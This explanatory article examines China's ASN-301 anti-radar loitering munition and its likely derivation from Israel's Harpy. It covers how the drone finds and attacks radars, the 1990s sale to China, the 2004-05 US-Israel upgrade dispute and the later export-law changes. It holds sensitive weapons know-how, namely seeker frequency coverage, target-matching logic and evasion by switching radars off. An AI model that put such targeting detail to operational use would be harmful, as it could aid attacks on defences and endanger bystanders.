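# China's ASN-301 drone and the claim that it was copied from Israel's Harpy

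## How do the Harpy and the ASN-301 find and attack a radar?

The ASN-301 is a Chinese drone that attacks radars. It is a loitering munition, meaning that it carries a built-in warhead, circles over an area until it finds a target, and destroys itself when it hits. The state aviation exporter CATIC (China National Aero-Technology Import & Export Corporation) first displayed a mock-up at an arms fair in Abu Dhabi in February 2017. Dombe (2017), in *China Unveils a Harpy-Type Loitering Munition*, relayed a report by the defence publisher Janes that the drone seemed to be a near-copy of the Harpy, which China had bought from Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) in the 1990s. A near-copy closely matches another weapon in shape and stated performance but may differ inside.

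The Harpy and the ASN-301 are designed to suppress air defences, which means destroying or silencing the radars and missiles that protect an area from air attack. Air defences need radar to find aircraft, but a radar reveals its position when it transmits. Each weapon carries an anti-radiation seeker, which detects these transmissions and steers the weapon towards their source. The seeker is passive, meaning it sends out no signal of its own, so it cannot find a radar that stays off.

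### One mission, from loading to detonation

Before launch, operators load the radar signals that the weapon may attack, known as preset targets. According to CATIC, the ASN-301 can hold eight. Operators also choose the area and time, but they do not need to know where any particular radar is, or whether there is one in the area. IAI advertises this as an advantage of the Harpy, which crews can launch "without prior intelligence on the target's location".

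The crew then fires the drone from a canister on a truck. The ASN-301's launcher carries six canisters. In Chinese television footage described in Mandal's *China conducts vehicle-launched loitering munition live-fire exercise*, a rocket booster appears to push the drone out before its propeller takes over. The broadcaster did not name the weapon, and Mandal says only that it may be an updated ASN-301. In the autonomous mode, no one has to make any decisions after launch.

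The drone flies itself to the target area along a preset route. Army Recognition's *China Tests ASN-301 Anti-Radar Drone Raising New Threats* reports that the ASN-301 navigates by GPS and inertial sensors. CATIC lists a top speed of 220 km/h, a range of 288 km and an endurance of four hours. By these figures, flying the full range at top speed would take about 80 minutes and leave more than two and a half hours for circling.

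Unlike an ordinary anti-radar missile, the Harpy and the ASN-301 can circle while they search for a target. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) gives a flight time of only about four and a half minutes for the American HARM missile, which also homes in on radar signals, and at least 2.7 hours for the Harpy. A pilot therefore has to fire a HARM at a radar already known to be there, or waste the missile. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) lists nine hours for the version of the Harpy that IAI now sells. Throughout that time, the drone flies a search pattern while its seeker picks up signals from radars below. CATIC says the ASN-301's seeker covers 2–16 GHz and has a detection range of 25 km.

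When the drone detects a signal, it compares it with its preset targets and attacks if they match. Watts and Bode write that the Harpy searches for prespecified radio frequencies and can home in on a match without immediate supervision by an operator. Nobody on the ground approves the target the drone selects, and they may not even know about it.

The drone dives towards the source of the signal. IAI advertises a vertical angle of strike for the Harpy. The ASN-301 has a laser proximity fuse, which sets off the warhead when it senses that the target is close, so the drone doesn't need a direct hit. The warhead throws out 7,000 fragments and has a destructive radius of 20 m. Spread evenly over a sphere of that radius, the fragments would come to about 1.4 per square metre. Real warheads don't spread their fragments evenly, but this rough figure helps explain why a near miss can wreck an antenna.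 The older Harpy carried a 32 kg warhead, according to FlightGlobal.

People may be able to intervene during the ASN-301's flight. Army Recognition's *Defense Industry of China unveils ASN-301 anti-radiation UAS Unmanned Aerial System* (2017) says the drone can operate either fully autonomously or under a remote operator, and a later article from the outlet says some variants may have a datalink for changing the target or calling off the attack. Which mode Chinese units train with is not public. Bode and Watts (2023) note in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* that many people consider the Harpy an autonomous weapon, but that it remains unclear whether any military has fielded it in that mode.

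### Four radars, four outcomes

Suppose an ASN-301 is circling in its autonomous mode, and one of its eight preset targets is a surveillance radar that transmits at 3 GHz.

If a radar comes on 25 km away and its signal is within the drone's frequency band and on its target list, the drone turns towards it. At its published top speed, the drone arrives in a little under seven minutes, and no person reviews the attack during that time.

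If the radar's crew switches it off after three minutes, with the drone still 14 km away, the seeker has no signal to follow. The drone might fly on to the radar's last estimated position or go back to circling, but it is unclear which from CATIC's published figures. Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, another weapon that analysts call a near-copy of the Harpy, reportedly breaks off and circles again, according to Watts and Bode. This is weak evidence about the ASN-301 at best, because drones that look alike can run different software. The attacker benefits in either case, because the radar cannot guide missiles while it stays off to avoid the drone.

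The seeker cannot detect a radar that transmits at 1.3 GHz, which is below its band, so the drone would not react even if that radar were among its preset targets.

Army Recognition lists the American AN/TPS-77 among the radars that the ASN-301 is particularly well suited to attack, but the same article gives the seeker's band as 2–16 GHz. The AN/TPS-77 is a long-range surveillance radar that works in the L-band, from 1 to 2 GHz, so on those figures the ASN-301 could not detect or attack it. The article's other American example, the SPY-1 radar on warships, transmits at a little over 3 GHz, which is within the seeker's band. The claim about the AN/TPS-77 might still be right if the drone in the Chinese footage is an updated version whose seeker reaches lower frequencies, but the published figures don't support it.

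The last and most troubling case is one in which the 3 GHz signal comes from a radar of the listed type that belongs to a neutral country or stands beside a block of flats. Armies buy radars on the export market, so the same type can be in use on both sides of a border. The seeker measures a radio signal, which can indicate the type of radar but not who owns it or whether people live next door. Nothing in CATIC's figures suggests that the drone would refrain from attacking. The 20 m radius describes the warhead's effect on its target, and fragments fly further than that, so it is not a safety distance for bystanders.

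Only the choices made before launch protect the neutral radar and the people in the flats, and those choices are coarse. If the seeker receives equally well in every direction, a range of 25 km covers almost 2,000 square kilometres at any moment. The information behind the choices may also be hours old by the time the drone dives. Bode and Watts warn that with loitering munitions in general, it becomes harder to predict where, when and against whom they will use force. They recommend keeping the ones that work autonomously out of populated areas altogether.

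### What the published figures leave open

CATIC's figures are a seller's claims about a weapon it displayed as a mock-up. If they are accurate, the seeker cannot detect signals below 2 GHz, a list limits which radars the drone attacks, and the warhead does not need a direct hit.

They do not specify what a preset target consists of. It could be just a frequency, or a fuller signature that includes the length and spacing of the radar's pulses. Many unrelated radars share a frequency, so a drone that checked nothing else would make more mistakes. The 25 km figure is also hard to interpret, because a receiver picks up a powerful transmitter from further away than a weak one, and CATIC does not say which radar the figure refers to.

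It is also unclear which radar the drone attacks if two listed radars transmit at once, or where it comes down if it runs out of fuel without finding one. Watts and Bode report that operators of the Harpy NG, a later Israeli version, can program a secondary target or a designated area for ditching. No comparable detail is public for the ASN-301.

### Is this autonomous attack?

In an autonomous attack, a weapon searches for, selects and attacks a target with no human decision after launch. The mission described above fits that definition.

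IAI, the Harpy's maker, calls the drone a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" in its brochure, *HARPY*. This is marketing language, but IAI seems to mean something specific by "autonomous". It markets a smaller relative, the Mini Harpy, as "Fully Autonomous & MITL" (man in the loop), treating these as two separate modes. The Harpy's product page lists only the autonomous mode.

Paul Scharre, who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, defines such a weapon in The Cipher Brief, an American security outlet, as a device that searches for targets, decides to engage them and engages them "on its own". In their 2015 paper, Scharre and Horowitz counted the Harpy as one of the rare weapons that already met this standard. The Pentagon similarly defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention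 by an operator. Its definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. The ASN-301 would therefore still count as autonomous if an operator could call off its attack by datalink, as long as the drone could attack without an operator's approval.

Philip Breedlove, a retired general and former NATO commander in Europe, disagrees in the same Cipher Brief article. "In my opinion there are no truly autonomous weapons," he said, arguing that humans configure the weapons, launch them and designate the areas they go to. He was speaking of autonomous weapons in general, but his argument fits the Harpy well. People write the list and draw the area, and those two choices determine most of what happens in the four cases above.

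The two men hardly differ on the facts. Scharre said on a Council on Foreign Relations podcast that people design, build and launch such weapons, and Breedlove accepts that the weapons then kill targets "that they autonomously recognize". They disagree about whether choosing a type of target and an area amounts to choosing the target. It very nearly does with a HARM, because the pilot has one particular radar in mind and the missile has no time to look for another, but it does not with a drone that circles for hours. Scharre's usage better describes the fourth case, in which nobody chose the neutral country's radar and the crew might learn of the strike only from the news.

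Breedlove's point is stronger as a claim about responsibility. Horowitz (2025) makes roughly that claim in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, arguing that American policy requires human judgement over the use of force but not a human in the loop, and that a commander who authorises an autonomous weapon has exercised that judgement and remains accountable for the result.

No treaty defines what makes a weapon "autonomous". Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

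The Harpy and the ASN-301 can do this without artificial intelligence in the current sense. They need a receiver, a stored list of signals and a rule to steer towards any signal that matches an entry. Scharre and Horowitz point out that a loitering munition's sensor and algorithm may be no more sophisticated than those of an ordinary guided missile, and that it differs in how long it flies and how much ground it covers. ARI, an American policy group, counts Harpy-class weapons among the systems that have selected and engaged targets for decades. It contrasts the fixed if-then rules of older systems with machine learning, where engineers train the software on data and cannot fully predict what it will do. Bode and Watts surveyed 24 loitering munitions and found references to AI for only two, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2.

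Their recommendations include a ban on machine learning in the targeting functions of these weapons. The ban would not cover a Harpy that runs on a fixed list, but their proposed controls on search time and search area would.

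## How did China get the Harpy, and what did the United States block?

IAI sold the Harpy to China in the 1990s, and the United States let the sale go ahead. In 2004 and 2005 it stopped Israel from doing further work on the same drones. Israel called that work repair, while the Pentagon called it an upgrade.

### What Israel sold

Accounts of the sale give different dates. FlightGlobal, citing US sources, says China bought the drones in 1994. The US Congressional Research Service (2006) puts the sale in 1999. *Trade in and licensed production of major conventional weapons*, the arms-trade register of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, lists an order in about 1998 and deliveries in 1998 and 1999. These dates are consistent if the two sides signed in 1994 and IAI delivered at the end of the decade, but the contract is not public.

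The number of drones is even less certain. Shichor (2005) wrote in *The U.S. Factor in Israel's Military Relations with China* that Israel had reportedly sold China about 100 Harpys by 1999, for about $55–70 million. SIPRI estimates 50. An unnamed source in UPI's *Israel's China-U.S. weapons dilemma* (2004) put the number at a few tens. All these figures are based on press reports, anonymous sources or estimates.

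Turkey's purchase offers a rough check. SIPRI lists 108 Harpys in a deal probably worth $76 million, or about $700,000 each. At that rate, $55–70 million would buy 78 to 99 drones, so the reported price fits the higher number better. This is weak support, because the cost per drone depends on how many launchers and spare parts the deal includes, and the price and the number may well come from the same press reports.

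There is no good evidence that China also bought the right to build the Harpy. SIPRI's register covers production licences as well as sales, and the only Israeli licence it lists for China is for the Python-3, an air-to-air missile. Evron (2013), in *Between Beijing and Washington*, mentions unconfirmed reports that Israel's arms deals with China up to 2000 included manufacturing know-how as well as hardware. Those reports list the Harpy alongside tank upgrades, radios and night-vision systems, but Evron does not specify what know-how, if any, came with the drone. A secret transfer remains possible, since it might not appear in SIPRI's register.

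### Did Washington approve the sale?

Voice of America's *US, Israel Discuss Curbs on Israeli Weapons Sales* (2005) says Israel sold the drones "with U.S. approval", which is probably too strong. The article also says the United States objected to the new parts because it feared they would let the drones attack anti-aircraft radars. The Harpy could do that from the start, so the article may be unreliable on other details too.

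According to Shichor, Israel told Washington about the deal, and Washington was upset but did not explicitly object. Alex Fishman, a defence specialist at the Israeli newspaper Yediot Aharonot, gave much the same account in a column that UPI quoted, and added that Israeli officials took the lack of determined objections as permission. Sources in Washington also said in Globes' *It's nothing like the Phalcon deal* that the United States had consented, though one said it did so "with gritted teeth".

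Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's policy chief, reportedly told people close to him the opposite, that Israel had neither reported the sale nor received approval for it. This account is second-hand, and Feith took office only in 2001, so he may not have known what Israel had told the previous administration. There may never have been a formal approval. UPI reported that Israel had committed to seeking American consent only for systems with American components or know-how, and Israeli officials maintained that the Harpy had none. Most likely Israel told Washington about the sale and Washington did not stop it.

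### The Phalcon precedent

The United States was more concerned about Israel's next big sale to China. In 1996 Israel agreed to fit four Russian-supplied aircraft with the Phalcon, a long-range radar that tracks many air and surface targets at once. The Arms Control Association, an American policy group, put the deal at about $1 billion and reported that US officials believed the system contained no American technology. They still opposed the sale because, according to Evron, the Phalcon would shift the balance in the Taiwan Strait towards China and could cost American lives if US forces fought there.

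Israel cancelled the sale in July 2000, under implicit threats to its military aid, and later agreed to pay China $350 million in compensation. After that, Israeli exporters could no longer feel secure about a sale just because the product contained no American parts.

Israel also agreed to consult Washington about defence exports to China, and in January 2003, according to Israeli press reports, it suspended all contacts with China on arms exports. It apparently also promised the United States that it would sell China nothing that could harm American security. Much of the Harpy dispute was about whether these promises covered work on drones that China already owned. Israel considered the work part of the 1990s deal, which came before the promises, while Washington considered it a new deal that needed American approval.

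### Repair or upgrade?

Shichor writes that in 2003 Israel agreed to renew China's stock of Harpy spare parts and informed Washington. FlightGlobal's US sources say the 2003 contract was for an upgrade. Harpy components probably arrived in Israel in August 2004, and by December the Pentagon had concluded that IAI meant to improve them.

FlightGlobal describes an improved Harpy with two additions, one of which was an electro-optical sensor (a camera) to work alongside the radar-seeking one. With a camera, the drone might still recognise the antenna or the vehicle carrying it after the crew had switched the radar off, which would take away the crew's simplest defence. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Seek to Cut Deal On China Arms Sales* reports that American officials feared new sensors might detect radar sites even when they were off. Shichor says such technology dates from after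 the original sale and went into a newer Harpy model, which Israel reportedly sold to Taiwan.

The other addition was a datalink. IAI's idea was to launch a squadron of drones towards an area and keep sending them updates, so that a ground station or a crewed aircraft could assign targets and set priorities. The upgrade would have made the Harpy more dangerous to a radar crew, but it would also have let people choose its targets after launch, which they couldn't do with the older version.

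China may not have ordered any of this. FlightGlobal was describing the improved version IAI had developed, not the terms of the Chinese contract, and Shichor says only that the upgrade "may have included" the new sensors.

Amos Yaron, the director general of Israel's defence ministry, denied that there was an upgrade, telling a parliamentary committee in December 2004 that the talk was only "about spare parts, nothing beyond that". Yediot Aharonot reported that Yaron had also told the Pentagon of a Chinese request for seven more kits in 2004, which he had ordered his officials not to deliver. An unnamed Israeli analyst told Globes that the parts were few, small and unimportant.

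Other Israelis cast doubt on this account. A defence official told UPI that the agreement with China provided for maintenance and upgrading, and that Israel was only following it. Globes' *Harpy UAV compromise with US* (2005) quotes Israel's defence minister, Shaul Mofaz, speaking in March 2005 of "the fate of the upgrade". Neither had much reason to concede the American point, so their statements deserve more weight than the denials. Israel had probably agreed to some kind of upgrade, though how much it would have added is unknown.

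### The American and Israeli cases

The United States was worried about Taiwan. In June 2004, half a year before the dispute became public, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2004 Report to Congress* warned that China's Harpys posed "a significant threat" to important military sites on Taiwan and to US forces in the region. The commission gave the drone's range as about 500 km, enough to cross the Taiwan Strait and reach any radar on the island. Chinese forces had already used Harpys in a 2002 exercise, which the Washington Times placed in Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan.

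The commission's warning was about the drones China already had, so it was a criticism of the original sale, to which Washington had not firmly objected. It did not cover what an upgrade would add. But if the commission was right about the old Harpy, a version that could find radars that were not transmitting would be a greater threat.

Israel mainly argued that the technology was its own. The Harpy contained no US-made subsystems, and Globes (2004) reported that Yaron insisted Israel had broken no American law and no obligation to the United States. China had also paid for the drones, so keeping them would have meant seizing a customer's property.

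This is a good answer to the charge that Israel re-exported American technology, but a weaker one to the charge that it broke its 2003 assurance. That assurance concerned harm to American security, regardless of who had made the parts. According to Flight Daily News, American officials also disputed Israel's claim, arguing that the upgrade used new technology the United States had shared with Israel. If they were right, the claim would hold for the drones Israel sold in the 1990s but not for the improved ones. Neither government made public the evidence that would settle this.

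### Pressure and settlement

In December 2004, news broke that the Pentagon wanted Israel to scrap the upgrade and keep what China had sent. Accounts differ on whether this was whole drones or only components. Dawn's *China condemns US pressure over drones* (2004) reported that Tang Jiaxuan, a senior Chinese official visiting Jerusalem, called outside interference "groundless and unreasonable". Chinese officials were otherwise restrained, and a diplomat at China's embassy in Tel Aviv said they had learned from the Phalcon affair not to make a public issue of the dispute.

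The Pentagon then stopped sharing information with Israel on the Joint Strike Fighter, the American-led programme to develop the F-35 combat aircraft, in which Israel was a junior participant. The Forward's *U.S. Suspends Cooperation With Israel on Fighter Jet* reported this in 2005, adding that the Pentagon still intended to sell Israel the finished aircraft. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon also suspended several other joint programmes, held up some shipments of military equipment and refused to deal with Yaron. The commission's *Recommendations to Congress* (2004) had proposed a similar measure, restricting access to American cooperative defence programmes for foreign contractors that sold sensitive military technology to China.

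In August 2005 the US and Israeli defence ministries signed a memorandum of understanding, the text of which is classified. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Reach China Arms Deal* cites an outside expert who expected the first step to be ending the Harpy contract, with Israel compensating China. Israel also agreed to tighten its export rules and consult Washington about sales to sensitive countries.

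Sources disagree about how much say this gave Washington. The U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S., Israel Agree To Consult on Future Israeli Weapons Sales* (2005) includes a Pentagon spokesman's assurance that there would be no American veto. Evron, however, writes that Washington had demanded the right to approve all Israeli exports to China of defence and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), and that exports of certain items did reportedly need American approval afterwards. Israel had just lost access to the F-35 programme, so it may have deferred to Washington even without a written veto.

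Israel did not carry out the upgrade, and the usual account is that it returned the drones to China unchanged. Reports from the time are less consistent. In May 2005 Globes described a compromise in which Washington dropped its demand that Israel confiscate the drones, but the story came from a newsletter that cited a senior Chinese source. A month later the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that Israel would not return the components. Both reports could be true if IAI sent back the drones and kept some parts. Shichor notes that most if not all of China's Harpys had never left China, so the settlement left China with the original weapon but without the upgrade.

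The fighter programme took longer to settle. In October Air & Space Forces Magazine cited a Haaretz report that Israel would stay out until its parliament passed a new law on arms exports. On 4 November Mofaz announced that Israel had rejoined. Washington had decided not to wait for the law, according to Globes' *Israel back in F-35 fighter project* (2005).

### The change in Israeli law

Israel passed the law anyway. Until 2006 SIBAT, the defence ministry unit that licensed Israel's arms exports, also promoted them. Evron writes that other ministries had little part in the decisions, and that American officials blamed this arrangement for both the Phalcon and the Harpy crises. In 2006 the ministry moved licensing to a separate division. *Defense Export Control in 2007*, from the Israeli security institute INSS, directly links the new division to the rift with Washington over China. The foreign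 ministry and the ministry of industry and trade also gained a formal role.

The Israeli Ministry of Defense's *Defense Export Control Law, 5766-2007* (2007) made the new system law. It lists national security, foreign relations and international obligations among the purposes of export control. Companies need one licence to negotiate a defence sale and another to export equipment or pass on know-how, even by word of mouth. The law draws its control lists from two international agreements that Israel has not joined: the Wassenaar Arrangement, on conventional arms and dual-use goods, and the Missile Technology Control Regime.

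Under these rules, the argument over whether IAI was repairing or upgrading the Harpys would matter much less. The law defines export as any transfer of defence equipment out of Israel, and its definition of know-how covers maintenance and repair as well as upgrades. IAI would presumably need a licence to send a refurbished Harpy part to a Chinese customer, and officials could refuse because of who the customer was.

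Israel's Defense Export Control Agency still bases its controls on the 2007 law, but in practice the restrictions on China go further. Evron reports that Israel ended defence exports to China altogether, and that critics accused the defence ministry of blocking sales the United States would have allowed. They pointed to the 2008 Beijing Olympics, where the ministry's ban on selling security equipment to China kept Israeli companies out while other Western firms won work.

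## Was the ASN-301 reverse-engineered from the Harpy?

When the dispute over the upgrade ended in 2005, China still had its original Harpys but no prospect of better ones from Israel. The usual story is that Chinese engineers then reverse-engineered them, taking examples apart and measuring them to work out how to build the drone, but nobody has published direct evidence of how the ASN-301's designers worked. China had the means and a motive, and the ASN-301 looks like a Harpy, but so do several older drones from other countries.

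### What China has shown in public

The ASN-301 is probably older than its 2017 debut in Abu Dhabi suggests. Chinese Military Aviation, an enthusiast site, describes images from April 2011 that appear to show a Chinese version of the Harpy. A table from the Vertical Flight Society, an American engineering association, also dates the ASN-301's unveiling to 2011.

On 30 July 2017, five months after the Abu Dhabi fair, China held a parade at the Zhurihe training base in Inner Mongolia for the 90th anniversary of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). *Xi inspects troops as China's military might on show* (Zhao, 2017), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported that the parade included "anti-radar and communication-jamming drones" but named no model. *China Shows New Fighters, Missiles and Drones*, in the aviation trade publication AIN, named the ASN-301, which was carried on a launch truck like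 the one at the fair. The article also took the parade as a sign that the new weapons were already in service, since the PLA does not usually parade equipment it is still testing.

The drone was then shown at arms fairs again. Army Recognition's *China Unveils ASN-301 Loitering Munition Similar to Iranian Shahed-136 and Israeli Harpy* (2024) described it as new when it appeared at a show in Riyadh in February 2024, seven years after its debut. That November the outlet reported a new launch truck, and Shephard's *IDEX 2025* (2025) reported the drone on display in Abu Dhabi again.

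The Eastern Theater Command, the PLA command that faces Taiwan, carried out the live firing that Mandal described. State television reported it on 27 October, and it may be the same test that Army Recognition's *China tests ASN-301 anti-radar drone* covered in 2025. Mandal thought the weapon could soon enter service, which conflicts with AIN's reading of the parade unless the drone in the footage was an updated version.

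### Who makes it, and what is it called?

Sources link the drone to the Chinese companies CATIC, AVIC, Xi'an ASN and Norinco. Some of these are probably just sellers. CATIC is the export arm of AVIC, the state aircraft conglomerate, so Mandal may name AVIC as the developer only because of who was selling the drone.

The ASN in the drone's name suggests Xi'an ASN Technology Group, a drone maker linked to Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. Chinese Military Aviation credits the university and the company with the Chinese Harpy. In the 1990s, the government appointed Zhu Xiaoping, an engineer at the university, chief designer of an anti-radiation drone, according to a profile on Huanqiu, the website of the state-run Global Times. Zhu has since published under affiliations with both the university's drone institute and Xi'an ASN. Xi'an ASN is therefore the most likely designer, although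 the profile doesn't establish that Zhu's drone became the ASN-301.

The role of Norinco, a state arms company, is less clear. Army Recognition's *China boosts combat power with ASN-301 loitering munition launcher vehicle* (2024) says the ASN-301 is also known as the Norinco JWS-01 and the Feilong 300A. Chinese Military Aviation uses JWS-01 for the version in Chinese service and ASN-301 for the export version. Feilong is Norinco's brand name for its loitering munitions. The simplest explanation is that one drone has a military name and two export names. Alternatively, Norinco may sell its own variant, and journalists may have attached CATIC's figures to it.

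### How the claim hardened

The early reports were careful. The near-copy description that Dombe relayed in March 2017 was based only on the outside of a mock-up, which looked virtually identical to the Harpy. By August, AIN was calling the drone "reverse-engineered" without citing a source. The drone's only major public appearance in between was at the parade, where spectators, like visitors to the fair, could see only the outside.

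Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, repeated the claim in a 2018 study and cited Dombe's article, which doesn't mention reverse engineering. Kania also noted that she could not readily find an Israeli complaint. The lack of one proves little, because Israel had good reason not to remind Washington of a sale that had led to its temporary suspension from the F-35 programme.

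*China's Replica of Original Shahed-136 Drone Bought from Israel*, a later account from UAS Vision, says that Beijing reverse-engineered the drones because they were returned without their upgrade. Chinese Military Aviation estimates that the reverse-engineering began around 2005.

Huanqiu's profile suggests that China was working on its own anti-radiation drone at about the time the Harpys were arriving, years before Washington blocked the upgrade. In 1997 Zhu and his wife, the engineer Zhou Zhou, had packed for new jobs in Shanghai when the university's president persuaded them to stay by offering them the drone project.

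Zhu recalled working under a foreign technology blockade, which is hard to reconcile with IAI's sale of dozens of anti-radiation drones to China in the same decade. The profile celebrates Chinese engineers overcoming hardship, so if it omits foreign help, that would be weak evidence that there was none. Still, the earlier start complicates the usual account, because a team with its own project might not have needed to copy the Harpy, though it would also have been the obvious team to study one.

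China was still ordering spare parts for the Harpy from IAI in 2003, which suggests that it could not yet make them itself, or at least that buying them was easier. If Chinese engineers did copy the whole drone, they probably finished after that.

Some publications stop short of asserting that the ASN-301 was reverse-engineered. ADT (2023), a trade magazine, called it "a facsimile of the Harpy", and Shephard says only that it resembles one. Techtime's *Israeli Concept, Iranian Drone, American Copy* (2026) attributes the claim of reverse engineering to unspecified "later reports". Army Recognition's article on the test says the drone was inspired by the Harpy, a German drone and Iran's Shahed series. The Shahed's influence is doubtful, since Iran unveiled the Shahed-136 in 2021, four years after the ASN-301's debut. None of these articles adds evidence about how Chinese engineers designed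 the drone, so the number of articles should not make the claim more convincing.

### How close is the match?

The most useful source for a technical comparison is a Chinese review, *Development and prospect of anti-radiation unmanned aerial vehicles* (Zhu, Zhu et al., 2024), whose lead author is the same Zhu Xiaoping. It gives specifications for seven foreign drones, including the Harpy. It does not mention the ASN-301, but its figures can be compared with CATIC's figures for that drone.

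| Drone | Weight | Length | Wingspan | Top speed | Endurance | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASN-301 (China) | 135 kg | 2.5 m | 2.2 m | 220 km/h | 4 h | 288 km | Dombe; wingspan from Army Recognition |
| Harpy (Israel) | 135 kg | 2.7 m | – | 180 km/h | – | 500 km | Dombe |
| Harpy (Israel) | 135 kg | 2.6 m | 2.1 m | 250 km/h | about 5 h | – | Zhu and colleagues |
| Lark (South Africa) | 120 kg | 2.43 m | 2.1 m | 250 km/h | 4.5 h | – | Zhu and colleagues |
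| Marula (France) | 135 kg | 2.1 m | 2.24 m | 220 km/h | about 5 h | – | Zhu and colleagues |
| Dornier DAR (Germany) | 120 kg | 2.3 m | 2.0 m | 220 km/h | 3 h | – | Zhu and colleagues |

The ASN-301 and the Harpy weigh the same, and their lengths differ by 10 or 20 cm. Their wingspans differ by about 10 cm according to Army Recognition's figure, but the Vertical Flight Society gives the Chinese drone a span of 2.41 m, which would make it about 15 per cent wider than the Harpy. That would be a substantial change for a direct copy, but the larger figure may be a mistake.

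Army Recognition presents the ASN-301's higher top speed as a difference from the Harpy. This comparison depends on the Harpy top speed of 180 km/h given in Dombe's article. Zhu and colleagues give the Harpy a top speed of 250 km/h and a cruising speed of 200 km/h, which would make it faster than the ASN-301. The 180 km/h figure may be a cruising speed mislabelled as a top speed, or it may describe an earlier version.

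Range is even harder to compare because references disagree about the Harpy's. The ASN-301's 288 km is far less than the 500 km that some references give for the Harpy, but more than the 200 km that others give.

The sources may be using "range" to mean either the total distance a drone can fly on its fuel or the distance to a target area where it still has time to search. The Harpy's 500 km looks like a total distance, because at 185 km/h, the top speed Chinese Military Aviation gives, the drone would cover it in 2.7 hours, the minimum flight time Scharre and Horowitz reported. The ASN-301's 288 km can hardly be a total distance, since a drone that stays up for four hours flies 600 km even at 150 km/h.

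On that reading, the Chinese drone's total distance is greater than the Harpy's 500 km. But if the Harpy can fly for five hours at a cruising speed of 200 km/h, as Zhu and colleagues' figures imply, its total is 1,000 km, which is more than the ASN-301's. The common statement that the ASN-301 has a shorter range can't be relied on unless we know what each seller measured and which version of the Harpy it was.

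The launchers differ more clearly. Chinese Military Aviation says a Harpy truck can carry 18 launch boxes, while the Chinese trucks in its photographs carry six or nine. Zhu and colleagues write that one box may hold two drones, so a truck with nine boxes might still carry 18 drones. Either way, China seems to have designed its own launch vehicle.

### How much does the shape prove?

Several other drones share the Harpy's triangular wing and rear propeller, so the layout is less distinctive than it seems when the ASN-301 is compared with the Harpy alone. Zhu and colleagues list this layout for six of the seven drones they cover: the Harpy, two German designs, one French and two South African. All six also launch from a box with a rocket booster.

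All six drones also have side-force panels, which are small upright surfaces that push a drone sideways without making it bank. Mandal saw retractable panels of this kind on the wings of the drone in the Chinese footage. UAS Vision seems to be describing the same parts when it says that the ASN-301 and the Harpy both have deployable antennas that are easily mistaken for stabilisers. Chinese Military Aviation also calls them antennas. Zhu and colleagues' description deserves more weight, since they work on such drones and list the panels as part of the airframe's layout. If they are right, the panels are weak evidence that the ASN-301 was copied from the Harpy in particular, because five other drones had them too.

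There are good engineering reasons for the similarity. According to Zhu and colleagues, an anti-radiation drone needs a lot of lift for little drag so it can stay up for hours, and it must turn sharply, especially sideways, to hit its target. It should be small enough for a launch box, with its wing blended into its body to make it harder to detect on radar. Engineers who started from these requirements could arrive at something like a Harpy on their own. Techtime similarly argues that a designer can reproduce the Harpy's basic layout without taking one apart.

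The ASN-301 also resembles the Marula, from the French company Sagem. The two have the same listed weight, top speed and seeker frequency bands, and their wingspans are within 4 cm of each other. The ASN-301 is closer to the Harpy in length, but it matches the Marula at least as well on the other figures. Analysts name the Harpy because China bought Harpys, and that purchase is much better evidence of copying than the similar shape is.

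### Where did the Harpy's design come from?

The Harpy may not have been an entirely original design either. By one account, the South African company Kentron sold IAI the designs for its ARD-10 loitering drone in the late 1980s, and IAI used them to develop the Harpy, which first flew in 1989. Another Kentron drone, the Lark, fits this account because it has the same wingspan and type of 38-horsepower rotary engine as the Harpy, though it is slightly shorter and lighter.

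Zhu and colleagues instead write that IAI began work in secret in the early 1980s and that Israel's military decided to use the platform of the DAR, a German anti-radar drone. By the review's own chronology, however, Germany chose Dornier to develop the DAR fully only in 1989, the year of the Harpy's reported first flight. German work on small anti-radar drones went back to the 1970s, though, so IAI could have drawn on an earlier design. The review's lead author also works for the likely maker of the ASN-301, which has an interest in presenting the Harpy as derivative.

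UAS Vision mentions both the DAR and the ARD-10 as believed inspirations for the Harpy. If IAI did learn from them, some features the ASN-301 shares with the Harpy are older than the Harpy. Zhu and colleagues cite articles on anti-radiation drones in Chinese journals from 1991 and 1996, so Chinese engineers could have known about this family of drones without having one to inspect.

### How far does the evidence go?

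The ASN-301 is certainly similar in shape to the Harpy. It is fair to call it a near-copy, although the performance figures are too inconsistent to show how close the copy is.

It is also likely that the Harpy influenced the Chinese design. China had bought an estimated 50 to 100 Harpys and had a team building a weapon of the same type. It had also copied foreign drones before. USCC's *China's Military UAV Industry* (2013), from the US congressional commission that had warned about China's Harpys in 2004, describes how China reverse-engineered a Soviet target drone, the La-17, and later an American Firebee that the PLA had recovered in North Vietnam. The commission adds that China has relied largely on its own development since the 1980s, so these cases are weaker evidence about a drone that appeared around 2011. Even so, someone on the Chinese team very likely examined the inside of a Harpy.

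Reverse engineering is a stronger claim, because it means that the team worked out how to build its drone by studying the Israeli one. This is plausible for the airframe, and perhaps more likely than not, but it is inferred from China's access to the Harpy and the resemblance between the two drones. Nobody has published a teardown of an ASN-301, a part that matches one from a Harpy, or testimony from someone who worked on the project. Engineers could settle much of the question by comparing the internal structure, fittings and wiring of a wrecked ASN-301 with the Harpy's. Differences would make a direct copy much less likely, but would not rule out Israeli influence.

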